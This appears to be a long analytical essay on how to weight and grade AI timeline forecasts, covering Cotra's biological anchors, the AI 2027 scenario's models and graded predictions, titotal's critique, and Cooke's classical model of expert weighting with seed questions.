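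Alexander concludes that the anchors hardly mattered, because keeping only the medium horizon barely changes the model's estimates. But this follows from how Cotra weighted the anchors. Those that require less compute than the medium horizon have a total weight of 35%, as do the long horizon, evolution and "none of these" combined, so the median falls in the medium horizon with or without them. At Cotra's growth rate, keeping only the short horizon would give a date 7 years earlier than keeping only the medium horizon, and keeping only the long horizon would give one 6 years later.

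Critics of the report have emphasised this freedom. One forecaster kept all of Cotra's projections, replaced her distribution over the compute requirement with one he found more reasonable, and got a median of about 2030. Crox got the same date by correcting the inputs to Davidson's model. If the same framework can produce 2030 or 2050, a sceptic can argue that modellers choose parameters to fit the date they already find intuitive. Defenders usually reply that working with the parameters also changes people's intuitions. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that the model's output in 2020 was close to her overall view at the time, which is consistent with both explanations.

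Another critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, argued that the model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue, and added that its forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks the main objection was mistaken, because a model can produce useful dates from an assumption about hardware, but the forecast of algorithmic progress was the input that turned out to be wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that this has not happened so far, but grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI earlier than the 2050s.

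### What the input data can test

Suppose A is a claim about how much computation TAI requires, I is a set of projections, and D is the data on prices, spending and algorithms. If A and I are independent before the data arrive, Bayes' rule gives

P(A, I | D) ∝ P(A) × P(I) × P(D | I)

The last term does not contain A, so the data change the probability of the projections but not the probability of the compute requirement. Neither Cotra's good forecasts of spending nor her error about algorithms is therefore evidence for or against the anchors.

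The anchors become testable once effective compute reaches them. Growing 10.7-fold a year, effective compute reached about 10^29 FLOP by 2026, measured with 2020 algorithms. That is above the lifetime anchor's median, yet no AI has had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The lifetime anchor should therefore lose at least half of its 5% weight. Even if it lost all 5%, the medium horizon's weight would rise only from 30% to about 32%. Testing the short horizon will be more informative, because effective compute would pass its median around 2028 and it has four times the lifetime anchor's weight.

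Alexander considers the short horizon already ruled out, because METR's results show AI systems doing tasks that take people much longer than seconds without yet being AGI. This conflates two kinds of horizon. METR measures how long a task an AI system can complete, while Cotra's H is how much experience the system needs in training before it gets useful feedback. If short rounds of feedback can produce a system that completes tasks of several hours, that is evidence for the short-horizon anchor. Companies now train on longer tasks as well, so we can't tell which H is right from METR's results alone.

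### Credit, blame or a new date

According to AI Futures Project, faster progress than expected moved the forecast of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. One might lower the model's weight because its original inputs were wrong, or raise it because the same structure now gives a date that many forecasters find believable.

The example below applies the same choice to Epoch AI's mixture to show the effect of each response. The corrected probability of 80% is hypothetical, and the other four models keep their relative weights.

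| Treatment of biological anchors | Weight | Its chance of TAI by 2050 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.50 | 47% | 29% |
| Less weight, old inputs | 0.25 | 47% | 20% |
| More weight, old inputs | 0.75 | 47% | 38% |
| Same weight, corrected inputs | 0.50 | 80% | 45% |

Cotra's projections were too slow, and the sensible response is to correct the inputs and leave the weight on the anchors roughly unchanged. Lowering the weight would move the answer in the wrong direction by giving more influence to models that predict TAI even later. Raising it would bring the answer closer to the corrected one, but with the old inputs the weight would have to be about 0.95 for the answer to reach 45%, which would mean almost ignoring the other four models.

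Cotra deserves credit for forecasting spending, especially compared with the tournament's median forecast, and blame for her projection of algorithmic progress. A forecaster could use that record to decide whose spending projections to trust next time. The corrected model has no such record yet. Crox and others fitted it to data up to 2025, so matching those data does not count as a successful prediction, and agreeing with today's forecasts does not show that it will match the outcome.

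The error should also make the corrected forecast less confident. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn reran the model with his own inputs and got earlier dates. He also objected that Cotra had entered single values for the fall in chip prices and the gain from algorithms, instead of ranges that could change over time. Cotra did publish alternatives, and *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her probability of TAI by 2036 as 2% with conservative settings, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with aggressive ones. But the headline distribution used only the best guesses, and Alexander notes that it gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the current median. Replacing 3.6 with 10.7 and treating the new figure as certain would repeat the mistake, since growth at that rate could easily slow if companies run short of money,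 chips or electricity.

### Reading the report as a set of bounds

Holden Karnofsky found Cotra's report more informative about TAI than any other forecast, but he did not think it identified the most likely year. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he contrasts it with climate models, which try to include every major cause of warming. Cotra's model leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, such as the difficulty of finding training data for some tasks, or a breakthrough that makes large training runs unnecessary. Karnofsky expected companies to build TAI through many narrower systems and new ideas rather than one enormous training run.

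He used the model to judge which probabilities a person could reasonably hold.

| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

On this reading, a model can be useful even if its mechanism is wrong. If people will be able to afford even the most demanding training runs by some date, anyone who expects no TAI by then needs a reason other than a shortage of computation. Faster progress strengthens this argument by bringing that date closer.

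The limits on early dates have held up less well. With corrected inputs, Davidson's model puts the median in the late 2020s or early 2030s, which implies more than a 50% chance by 2036. That is outside the range Karnofsky could sympathise with. His bounds relied on the same projections as Cotra's median, so using the report as a set of bounds did not avoid an error about algorithms. Such bounds are also hard to score, since TAI arriving in 2035 would be compatible with any probability from 10% to 50%.

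### The record of brain-based forecasts

Forecasters could also weight a model by the track record of the family of methods it belongs to. People were comparing computers with brains to predict when AI would arrive long before Cotra did, and AI Futures Project thinks this approach has a "surprisingly good track record".

| Forecaster | When | Forecast for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | 2010 |
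| Hans Moravec | 1999 | 2040 |
| Ray Kurzweil | About 2000 | Late 2020s |
| Shane Legg | About 2000 | Late 2020s |

Only one of these dates, 2010, has passed, and it was wrong. Eleven years after choosing it, Moravec postponed his forecast by 30 years. The case for the method depends on Kurzweil and Legg, whose dates look good mainly because many forecasters now expect AGI at about the same time. Some of those forecasters use compute models derived from the same idea, so their agreement is only partly independent evidence for the method.

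AI Futures Project claims that these predictions hold up well against what the forecasters' contemporaries "probably would have said". That is a fair standard, since someone who in 2000 predicted the late 2020s could be closer than someone who predicted 2100, even if both were wrong. But applying it requires a list of what the contemporaries did say, and AI Futures Project does not give one.

Choosing which forecasters to cite is also a problem. Suppose ten people in 2000 had each picked a random date between 2005 and 2055. On average, two dates would have fallen in any given decade, so whichever decade later became popular, somebody could have cited those two as evidence for the forecasters' method. Yudkowsky took earlier attempts as evidence against biology-inspired timelines, which he called "the trick that never works" in an essay that Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors*,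 discusses at length. Forecasters will side with Yudkowsky if they remember Moravec's predicted date of 2010, and with AI Futures Project if they remember Kurzweil's prediction. A fair test would have to collect every brain-based forecast from a given period, including the forgotten ones, and compare them with forecasts made by other methods in the same years.

Even a good track record for Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg would not fully count in favor of Cotra's model. They asked when computers would perform as many operations per second as a brain. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a system, which also depends on the horizon length and the amount of data. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky wrote that Cotra's approach "doesn't have much history", and gave that as a reason to trust it less than climate models. If AGI arrived in 2029, Kurzweil's date would look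 accurate, but that would not show whether the short, medium or long horizon was the right anchor.

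## AI 2027 and credit for following benchmark trends

It took about five years for Cotra's projections to be graded thoroughly, but forecasters can check predictions of benchmark scores much sooner. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company fully automates its coding early in 2027 and then builds superintelligence within the year. The group published two timeline models with the scenario and has since graded its predictions twice. Those grades cover the scenario's early steps, so they aren't a track record for predicting the date of its main event.

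### The two April 2025 models

Both models forecast when a leading company will have a superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing budget. A superhuman coder would not by itself count as TAI, but Lifland and Jurkovic expected it to speed up AI research substantially.

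The simpler model, time-horizon extension, continues the trend in METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes four times out of five. It starts from 15 minutes, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a median doubling time of 4.5 months. That is a compromise between the doubling time of about 7 months that METR had found for the whole period since 2019 and the 3.5 months it had found from 2024 on, which came from few data points. The horizon grows until it reaches the length a superhuman coder needs. The model then adds a median of 4 months for making the system fast and cheap enough, allows for companies having better systems than they have released, and shortens the wait because AI helps with AI research.

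The two forecasters disagreed widely about the task length needed. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of human work. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real projects, but put the equivalent on METR's test tasks at 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.

The second model, benchmarks and gaps, starts from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that both people and AI systems have attempted. An S-shaped curve fitted to the best AI scores reached roughly the level of the best humans some time in 2026. The forecasters then listed what such a system would still lack and estimated how many months closing each gap would take at 2024's rate of progress. Two professional forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a third set of estimates.

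| Gap (median months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

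The sums understate the typical total because each estimate has a long upper tail. They still show why FutureSearch's date was so much later. Lifland and Jurkovic calculated their largest gap, for month-long tasks, from a required horizon and a doubling time, as in the first model. The two models therefore share a component, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

| Median date of a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
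|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 | 2027 | |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| All things considered | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

Lifland's overall median of 2030 is later than the medians of both his models. No weighting of those two models could produce it, because the median of a mixture always lies between the medians of its parts. He must have given a lot of weight to other factors, which included outside influences such as geopolitics and the economy. According to AI Futures Project, he also moved his date later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

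### How soon data could separate the curves

The time-horizon model contains a weighting problem of its own, because nobody knew what kind of curve the horizon would follow. Lifland gave a probability of 0.45 to exponential growth, 0.45 to superexponential growth and 0.10 to subexponential growth. Jurkovic's figures were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. On the exponential curve, every doubling takes the same time. On the superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so n doublings take

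4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

On the subexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before.

The table below follows the two main curves from 15 minutes in March 2025, leaving out the speed-up from AI's help with research. The last column is for a forecaster who starts with a weight of 0.50 on each curve and then sees METR measure a value exactly on the superexponential curve. This column assumes the measurement is as uncertain as METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, whose 95% interval had an upper bound 11 times its lower bound.

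| Date | Exponential | Superexponential | New weight on superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 60 minutes | 65 minutes | 0.50 |
| March 2026 | 95 minutes | 115 minutes | 0.51 |
| December 2026 | 6.4 hours | 16 hours | 0.75 |
| March 2027 | 10 hours | 38 hours | 0.91 |
| March 2028 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours | above 0.99 |

After 12 months the curves differ by only 20 minutes, and a single measurement can easily be wrong by several times that. The difference is very large by the third year, but METR has called measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the task suite it used for most of 2026. The superexponential curve reaches 16 hours around December 2026, when even a perfect measurement would raise its weight only from 0.50 to 0.75.

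Even 0.75 is too generous, because it is calculated as if the initial doubling time were known to be 4.5 months. An exponential curve with a doubling time of 3.5 months also reaches 16 hours in December 2026. METR estimated a 3.5-month doubling time for the period since 2024, and this is well inside the 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months that Lifland and Jurkovic used.

The forecast date depends heavily on the choice of curve. Before any later adjustments, the horizon reaches Lifland's threshold of 10 years (20,000 working hours) in about April 2031 on the exponential curve and April 2028 on the superexponential one, a difference of three years. It reaches Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months in about December 2028 and August 2027 respectively, a difference of 16 months. A forecaster therefore has to decide how much weight to give each curve before the measurements can help much.

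METR has also changed its task suite twice. It released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, so anyone comparing later results with the April 2025 forecast has to adjust for the change. In November, METR published further results from its evaluations of AI systems, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Longer tasks could let the suite measure longer time horizons, but if the measured horizon jumps when the tasks change, it will be hard to tell how much of the jump comes from better AI.

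The update also bears on one of the second model's gaps, working without ready-made feedback. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. AI systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Lifland's median estimate for closing this gap was 6 months, and FutureSearch's was about 18. The results don't show which estimate was closer, but they weaken the assumption that a system with a long horizon on automatically scored tasks can do the rest of an engineer's job.

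### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the models and their code, focusing mainly on the superexponential curve. Because the doubling times keep shrinking, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon in December 2028, whatever the horizon was in March 2025.

As a result, the starting point has little influence. Suppose that AI systems in March 2025 could handle only 15-nanosecond tasks instead of 15-minute ones. That would add about 36 doublings. Lifland's 10-year threshold would move more than 13 years later on the exponential curve, but only 8 months later on the superexponential curve. When a Reddit user tried this change in the full simulation, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely arrival date was still around mid-2026.

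It is hard to credit the model for following METR's data when its forecast would hardly change if the measured horizon were 60 billion times shorter. The forecast depends far more on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the April version allowed for no uncertainty in that figure.

titotal also objected that nobody had validated the curve. Run backwards, the model fitted METR's earlier measurements badly and implied implausible past speed-ups from AI. Many other curves would fit the same data and give different dates, as Moss's comparison later confirmed. Lifland and Jurkovic had pointed out that METR's trend was steeper after 2024, but titotal considered this weak support for one particular curve, since growth could have moved to a faster exponential or had a temporary boost from new training methods.

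The conceptual argument for the curve was that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems to require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this for AI systems, which learn from examples, because there are far more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones. The bent line that Nguyen and Fithian fitted to METR's data gives this doubt some support, because beyond its flat stretch, which ends at about 30 minutes, each doubling of task length adds about as much difficulty as the last. The flat stretch might also explain part of the acceleration around 2024, when leading systems were passing through it. However, METR's data contain few of the very long tasks on which the forecasters expected doublings to become easier.

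The AI Futures Project conceded several points, most importantly a bug in how the code calculated the speed-up from AI between the present and the arrival of a superhuman coder. If AI multiplied the rate of progress by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 at the end, the multiplier halfway should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Fixing the bug alone moved the median about nine months later. Together with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few smaller improvements, the fix moved the time-horizon model's median with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid both critics $500.

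The forecasters admitted that their thinking about the curve had been underdeveloped, and concluded that 0.45 was too low a weight for superexponential growth. Their main argument was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition. If a finite amount of effective compute is enough to produce such an AI, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They also thought that long tasks depend heavily on a shared set of skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that acquires those skills should improve at tasks of many lengths at once.

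The first argument is sound if AI will eventually beat people at every length. But it is also consistent with a horizon that grows exponentially until it reaches one month, or even ten years, and then shoots up, so it can't justify a 10% reduction that starts with the first doubling. The backwards test is weak support too. With the bug fixed, the superexponential version matched past horizons much better and the exponential version did worse, but the forecasters called the good match luck because they hadn't run the test before publishing.

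They gave a more general answer to the complaint about validation. People have to make decisions that depend on when advanced AI will arrive, and the alternative to an imperfect model is intuition alone. That is a reason to build the model and look at its output, but it doesn't settle how much weight the output deserves. Lifland's own overall forecast was already years later than either model's.

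### Why the median moved five years

The AI Futures Project replaced both models in December 2025. With Lifland's settings, the new model's median date for a superhuman coder was about five years later than the original time-horizon model's. The project breaks the change down by cause.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder | about 2 years |
| New parameter estimates | about 1 year |
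| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Including the computing power needed for experiments | about 1 year |

Slower growth in METR's 80% horizons accounts for about 0.6 years of the second row. That figure leaves out some favorable evidence, since Claude Opus 4.5 had done well on the 50% horizon. Most of the delay came from the forecasters rethinking how AI research works. In their old model, they had assumed without noticing that software improvements never get harder to find, so if AI doubled the speed of research, progress would stay twice as fast forever.

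With every parameter at its median, the old model gave January 2027 on the superexponential curve and September 2028 on the exponential one, while the new model gave December 2031. The shift is therefore about five years or a little over three, depending on which old curve is used, and the benchmark data explain only a small part of it in either case. Someone who had judged the April model by its fit to METR's 2025 results would have found it somewhat too fast but missed its larger problems, because the time horizon doesn't test them.

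The curve remained important in the new model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, calculated that switching from superexponential to exponential growth would delay his date for an automated coder by five years, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024 would bring the exponential date back to 2030. Kokotajlo considered METR's trend the best single source of evidence but was "quite nervous" about relying on it so much. He didn't know whether a one-month horizon would be enough for an automated coder or whether it might need a 100-year one. He also pointed out that the people who set the human times for longer tasks seemed more skilled than those who did the shorter ones, and that the way METR fits its curve can give an AI system a shorter horizon when it gets better at some tasks.

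### Grading the scenario

AI 2027 included numerical predictions for 2025 about benchmarks, company finances, computing power and how much AI speeds up research. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores each by the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The headline result was about 65% of the predicted pace.

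The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of in June, as predicted. Most qualitative predictions were on pace, though the race between leading companies was closer than in the scenario.

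Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about computing power, which had mostly kept pace. Weighting every prediction equally put progress at a mean of 75% and a median of 84% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. The graders thought this gave computing power too much influence, so they combined the predictions within each category before combining the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Weighting timeline models equally can likewise give too much influence to a group of similar models.

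METR's 80% horizon had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the April model, chosen from those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. This comparison is the fairer test of the model. The horizon had moved at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory in the group's original graph, which contained an error, but that comparison is a fairer test of what readers saw in April 2025.

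The next check of the horizon is even more complicated. The same April-model trajectory predicts an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. A trajectory made with the newer model to match AI 2027's speed predicts a horizon of about a year. Both are far above 16 hours, so the old suite couldn't have shown which was closer.

The lowest grades were for uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to research on AI software. The scenario started from too high an estimate of uplift in early 2025. AI Futures Project told a reader that it wrote AI 2027 before METR released its study, which found that experienced developers were slower with AI tools. By late 2025, the group thought uplift had reached about the level that AI 2027 had assumed for the start of the year. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, someone involved in the grading said that the low score came mostly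 from a revised estimate of the level of uplift, not of its growth. A forecaster who cares about the trend could reasonably give a much better grade.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project repeated the exercise and put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. Some of the improvement may come from changes in method, since the group dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor one for SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. It also stopped grading the prediction about the leading Chinese company's computing power because it had too little data. The scenario's biggest numerical miss was now its prediction of how much the public cares about AI. The scenario also had China's government consolidating the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which had not happened.

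Kokotajlo used 75% as his summary figure, which would put an automated coder in mid-2027, and noted that 60% would mean early 2028. These dates imply that the scenario reached that milestone around the end of 2026, about 20 months after publication. Different ways of averaging the February grades gave figures from 58% to 84%, which on that basis would put the date between spring 2027 and early 2028.

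### Ahead and behind in November 2026

The largest change since August is in the acceleration of progress due to AI, which had scored worst. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that this acceleration was five months ahead of AI 2027, after METR studied research at Anthropic. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. It would not have been surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

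Being five months ahead on one measure doesn't show how accurate the whole scenario is, and outsiders can't properly check the estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that the company redacted the most important evidence because it could help competitors. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless all concluded that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought many people were making an update they should have made months before, when Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were working.

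However, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports slower progress in data on how OpenAI uses AI internally. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than in AI 2027 or in extrapolations of METR's chart. Naam argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks that a computer can score, and so overstate what AI can do in messy real work.

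Both findings could be right. METR based its estimate of the pace at Anthropic on scores from well-specified tests, and AI might improve quickly on those but slowly on open-ended research. But a grader who judged AI 2027 by the speed-up at Anthropic would call it too cautious, while one who judged it by OpenAI's internal tasks would call it much too fast.

### From a pace score to a weight

A pace score such as "65% of the predicted pace" is not a likelihood, so it can't go directly into Bayes' rule. AI 2027's grade also can't justify raising or lowering the weight on Davidson's semi-informative priors, which don't predict SWE-bench scores or OpenAI's revenue.

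The accuracy of METR's trend is no basis for choosing between Lifland and Jurkovic either, because both extrapolated it. Even so, their dates for reaching the required horizon on the exponential curve are more than two years apart.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. Slow progress on a benchmark would therefore count somewhat against the first group's forecasts. But the article also notes that someone can have a long timeline because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI, and it calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. Fast progress on benchmarks would not count against a forecaster with that view.

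The grades are more useful for correcting a forecast than for weighting it. If events are moving at three quarters of the scenario's speed, a forecaster can stretch the remaining dates to match, much as Crox corrected the growth rates in Davidson's compute model. This assumes that the later steps will run late by the same proportion as the earlier ones. In AI 2027, the later steps depend increasingly on AI speeding up its own development. The forecasters had to rethink that part in December 2025, and the evidence on it from 2026 conflicts. In August, Kokotajlo weighed the stretched date alongside a model that already combined three other methods. The stretched date moved his forecast for the automated coder one month earlier.

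## Seed questions and whether near-term accuracy carries over

Nobody can convert the grades for AI 2027 directly into weights, but analysts in other fields do calculate weights from near-term questions. People who assess the risk from volcanoes, nuclear accidents or melting ice sheets often rely on experts whose main predictions can't be checked for decades. Many analysts first ask the experts seed questions, whose answers the analysts know or will soon know, and give more weight to those who do well. This makes sense only if experts who do well on the seed questions also tend to do well on the main one.

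### How Cooke's classical model sets weights

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known version of this method, the "classical model", in the 1980s. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the answer to every seed question. These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers if the expert's probabilities are accurate.

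The calibration score measures how well the answers fit that pattern. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, bases it on

r = 2N × Σᵢ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

Here N is the number of seed questions, pᵢ is the expected share of answers in interval i, and sᵢ is the actual share. A perfect fit gives r = 0. The calibration score is the probability that someone with accurate probabilities would get an r at least this large by chance. The analyst looks it up in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 means a good fit, and a score near 0 means the expert's probabilities are very unlikely to be right.

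An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst chooses a background range that covers all the experts' values. If every point in that range counts equally, the score is

Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/gᵢ)

where gᵢ is the share of the background range inside the expert's interval i. The analyst averages this over the questions. Narrow ranges score higher whether or not they contain the true answers.

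An expert's weight, before the analyst rescales the weights to sum to 1, is

w = calibration × information if calibration ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

The analyst tries different values of the cut-off α and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the highest product of calibration and information. Cooke includes a cut-off because, with it, experts maximise their expected score in the long run only by stating what they really believe.

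Suppose two forecasters answer ten seed questions, each with a background range of 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic short, each forecaster gives the same three values for every question.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 50% and 95% values | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
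| Product | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Forecaster B's 90% ranges missed four answers out of ten, when they should have missed about one. B still gets a weight of 0.38 because those ranges are only a third as wide as A's. With a cut-off above 0.10, B would get no weight. Calibration scores fall very quickly as misses accumulate. If six answers had fallen outside B's ranges, three above and three below, the calibration score would be 0.002 and the weight about 0.01, even without a cut-off.

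### Does it beat equal weights?

Experts differ widely on this test. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* (Colson and Cooke) found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. The differences don't seem to be due to luck. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) tested this by randomly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel. If good scores were only luck, the shuffled panels should have looked like the real ones, but the study rejected that hypothesis at significance levels of one in a million or smaller.

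Analysts rarely learn the answers to their main questions, so they test the method by holding back some of the seed questions. Colson and Cooke (2017) did this for the same 33 studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Each study had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. They calculated weights from 80% of a study's seed questions, scored the combined forecast on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. The performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. On average, the product of calibration and information was 1.44 times as high as with equal weights, but the ratio ranged from 0.44 to 7.5 across studies.

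In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), Robert Clemen hid one seed question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights won in 9 of them, too few to rule out chance. Cooke objected that this test is biased. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance on every toss of a coin, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If the weights are proportional to the likelihoods, the experts get equal weights and their combined forecast is 50%. Hiding one tail leaves more heads than tails, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and their combined forecast gives the hidden tail only a 32% chance. If a head is hidden instead, it also gets only a 32% chance.

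In *The effect of the number of seed variables on the performance*, Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) instead tried every possible way of splitting the questions.

| Analysis | Studies | Performance weights did better |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | 14 | 9 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | 62 | 45 |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49 | 42 |

The last row includes the 33 studies from the row above it. Cooke co-wrote both analyses. In a more independent check, Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 older studies but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke question those results because many of the values differ from published ones.

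The advantage of performance weights comes from narrower ranges. In the 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues report an average calibration score on hidden questions of 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, but performance weights made up for this with much higher information scores. Their central forecasts were somewhat better too, since the reported figures imply that the typical error was about 13% larger with equal weights. Someone who wants the most precise usable estimate should prefer performance weights. A timeline forecaster who worries mainly about overconfidence has less reason to, because equal weights were better calibrated.

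The method also needs at least one good expert. On panels whose best expert had a calibration score above 0.05, the ratio in favor of performance weights averaged 1.54, compared with only 1.14 on the other panels. If every timeline model is badly wrong, scoring them may not help much.

### What makes a seed question relevant

The hidden questions in these tests came from the same list as the others, so the results show that accuracy carries over between similar questions. The method only assumes that accuracy also carries over to the main question. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) calls this one of the method's most important assumptions.

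Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions that ask for a prediction in the same subject as the main question. If the main question is what percentage of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030, a good seed question asks for the percentage in recent years, shortly before an official report publishes it. Questions about the past or about a neighbouring subject are acceptable, but questions about the past of a neighbouring subject are a last resort. Seed questions should also have the same format as the main question. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how those quantities depend on each other.

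In *What is a Good Calibration Question?*, Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2022) tested whether relevance matters by including many questions from outside the experts' fields. Weights from irrelevant questions did about as well as weights from relevant ones. This is weak evidence that relevance hardly matters, because neither set of weights beat equal weights on calibration, and experts could not adapt their knowledge to very different fields. Hemming and colleagues advise analysts to use equal weights if they can't find relevant questions.

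The results may be similar because seed questions partly measure a general skill, such as giving ranges of a sensible width, which a person applies to any subject. A timeline model has no such skill. Its forecast for next year's training runs and its date for TAI can come from separate parts of the model, based on separate evidence, so the relevance of the seed questions probably matters more for models than for people.

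### A seed set for timeline models

Seed questions for AI timelines could cover the computation used in the largest training run, METR's time horizon, and the annual revenue of the largest AI company. Each would have an answer within a year or two, but the models give forecasts for very few of them.

| Source of forecasts | Largest training run | Time horizon | AI company revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
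| Biological anchors | Best guesses, with cautious and aggressive alternatives | None | None |
| Semi-informative priors | None, uses compute growth as an input | None | None |
| Insights-based and phase transitions models | None | None | None |
| Time-horizon extension, April 2025 | None | A distribution | None |
| AI 2027 scenario | Single figures for computing power | A single path | Single figures |

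Only the time-horizon model gives the kind of distribution that Cooke's method needs. For biological anchors, the analyst would have to decide which probabilities Cotra's cautious and aggressive settings stand for. The whole brain emulation model projects computing power, but not the size of AI training runs.

An analyst who gave zero weight to any model without a forecast for training runs would keep only biological anchors from Epoch AI's list. The probability of TAI by 2050 would rise from 29% to 47%, even though nobody had learned whether Cotra's estimate of the compute requirement is right. Biological anchors would gain weight just for being testable. Testability is useful because it lets people find mistakes, but it doesn't make a forecast more likely to be true.

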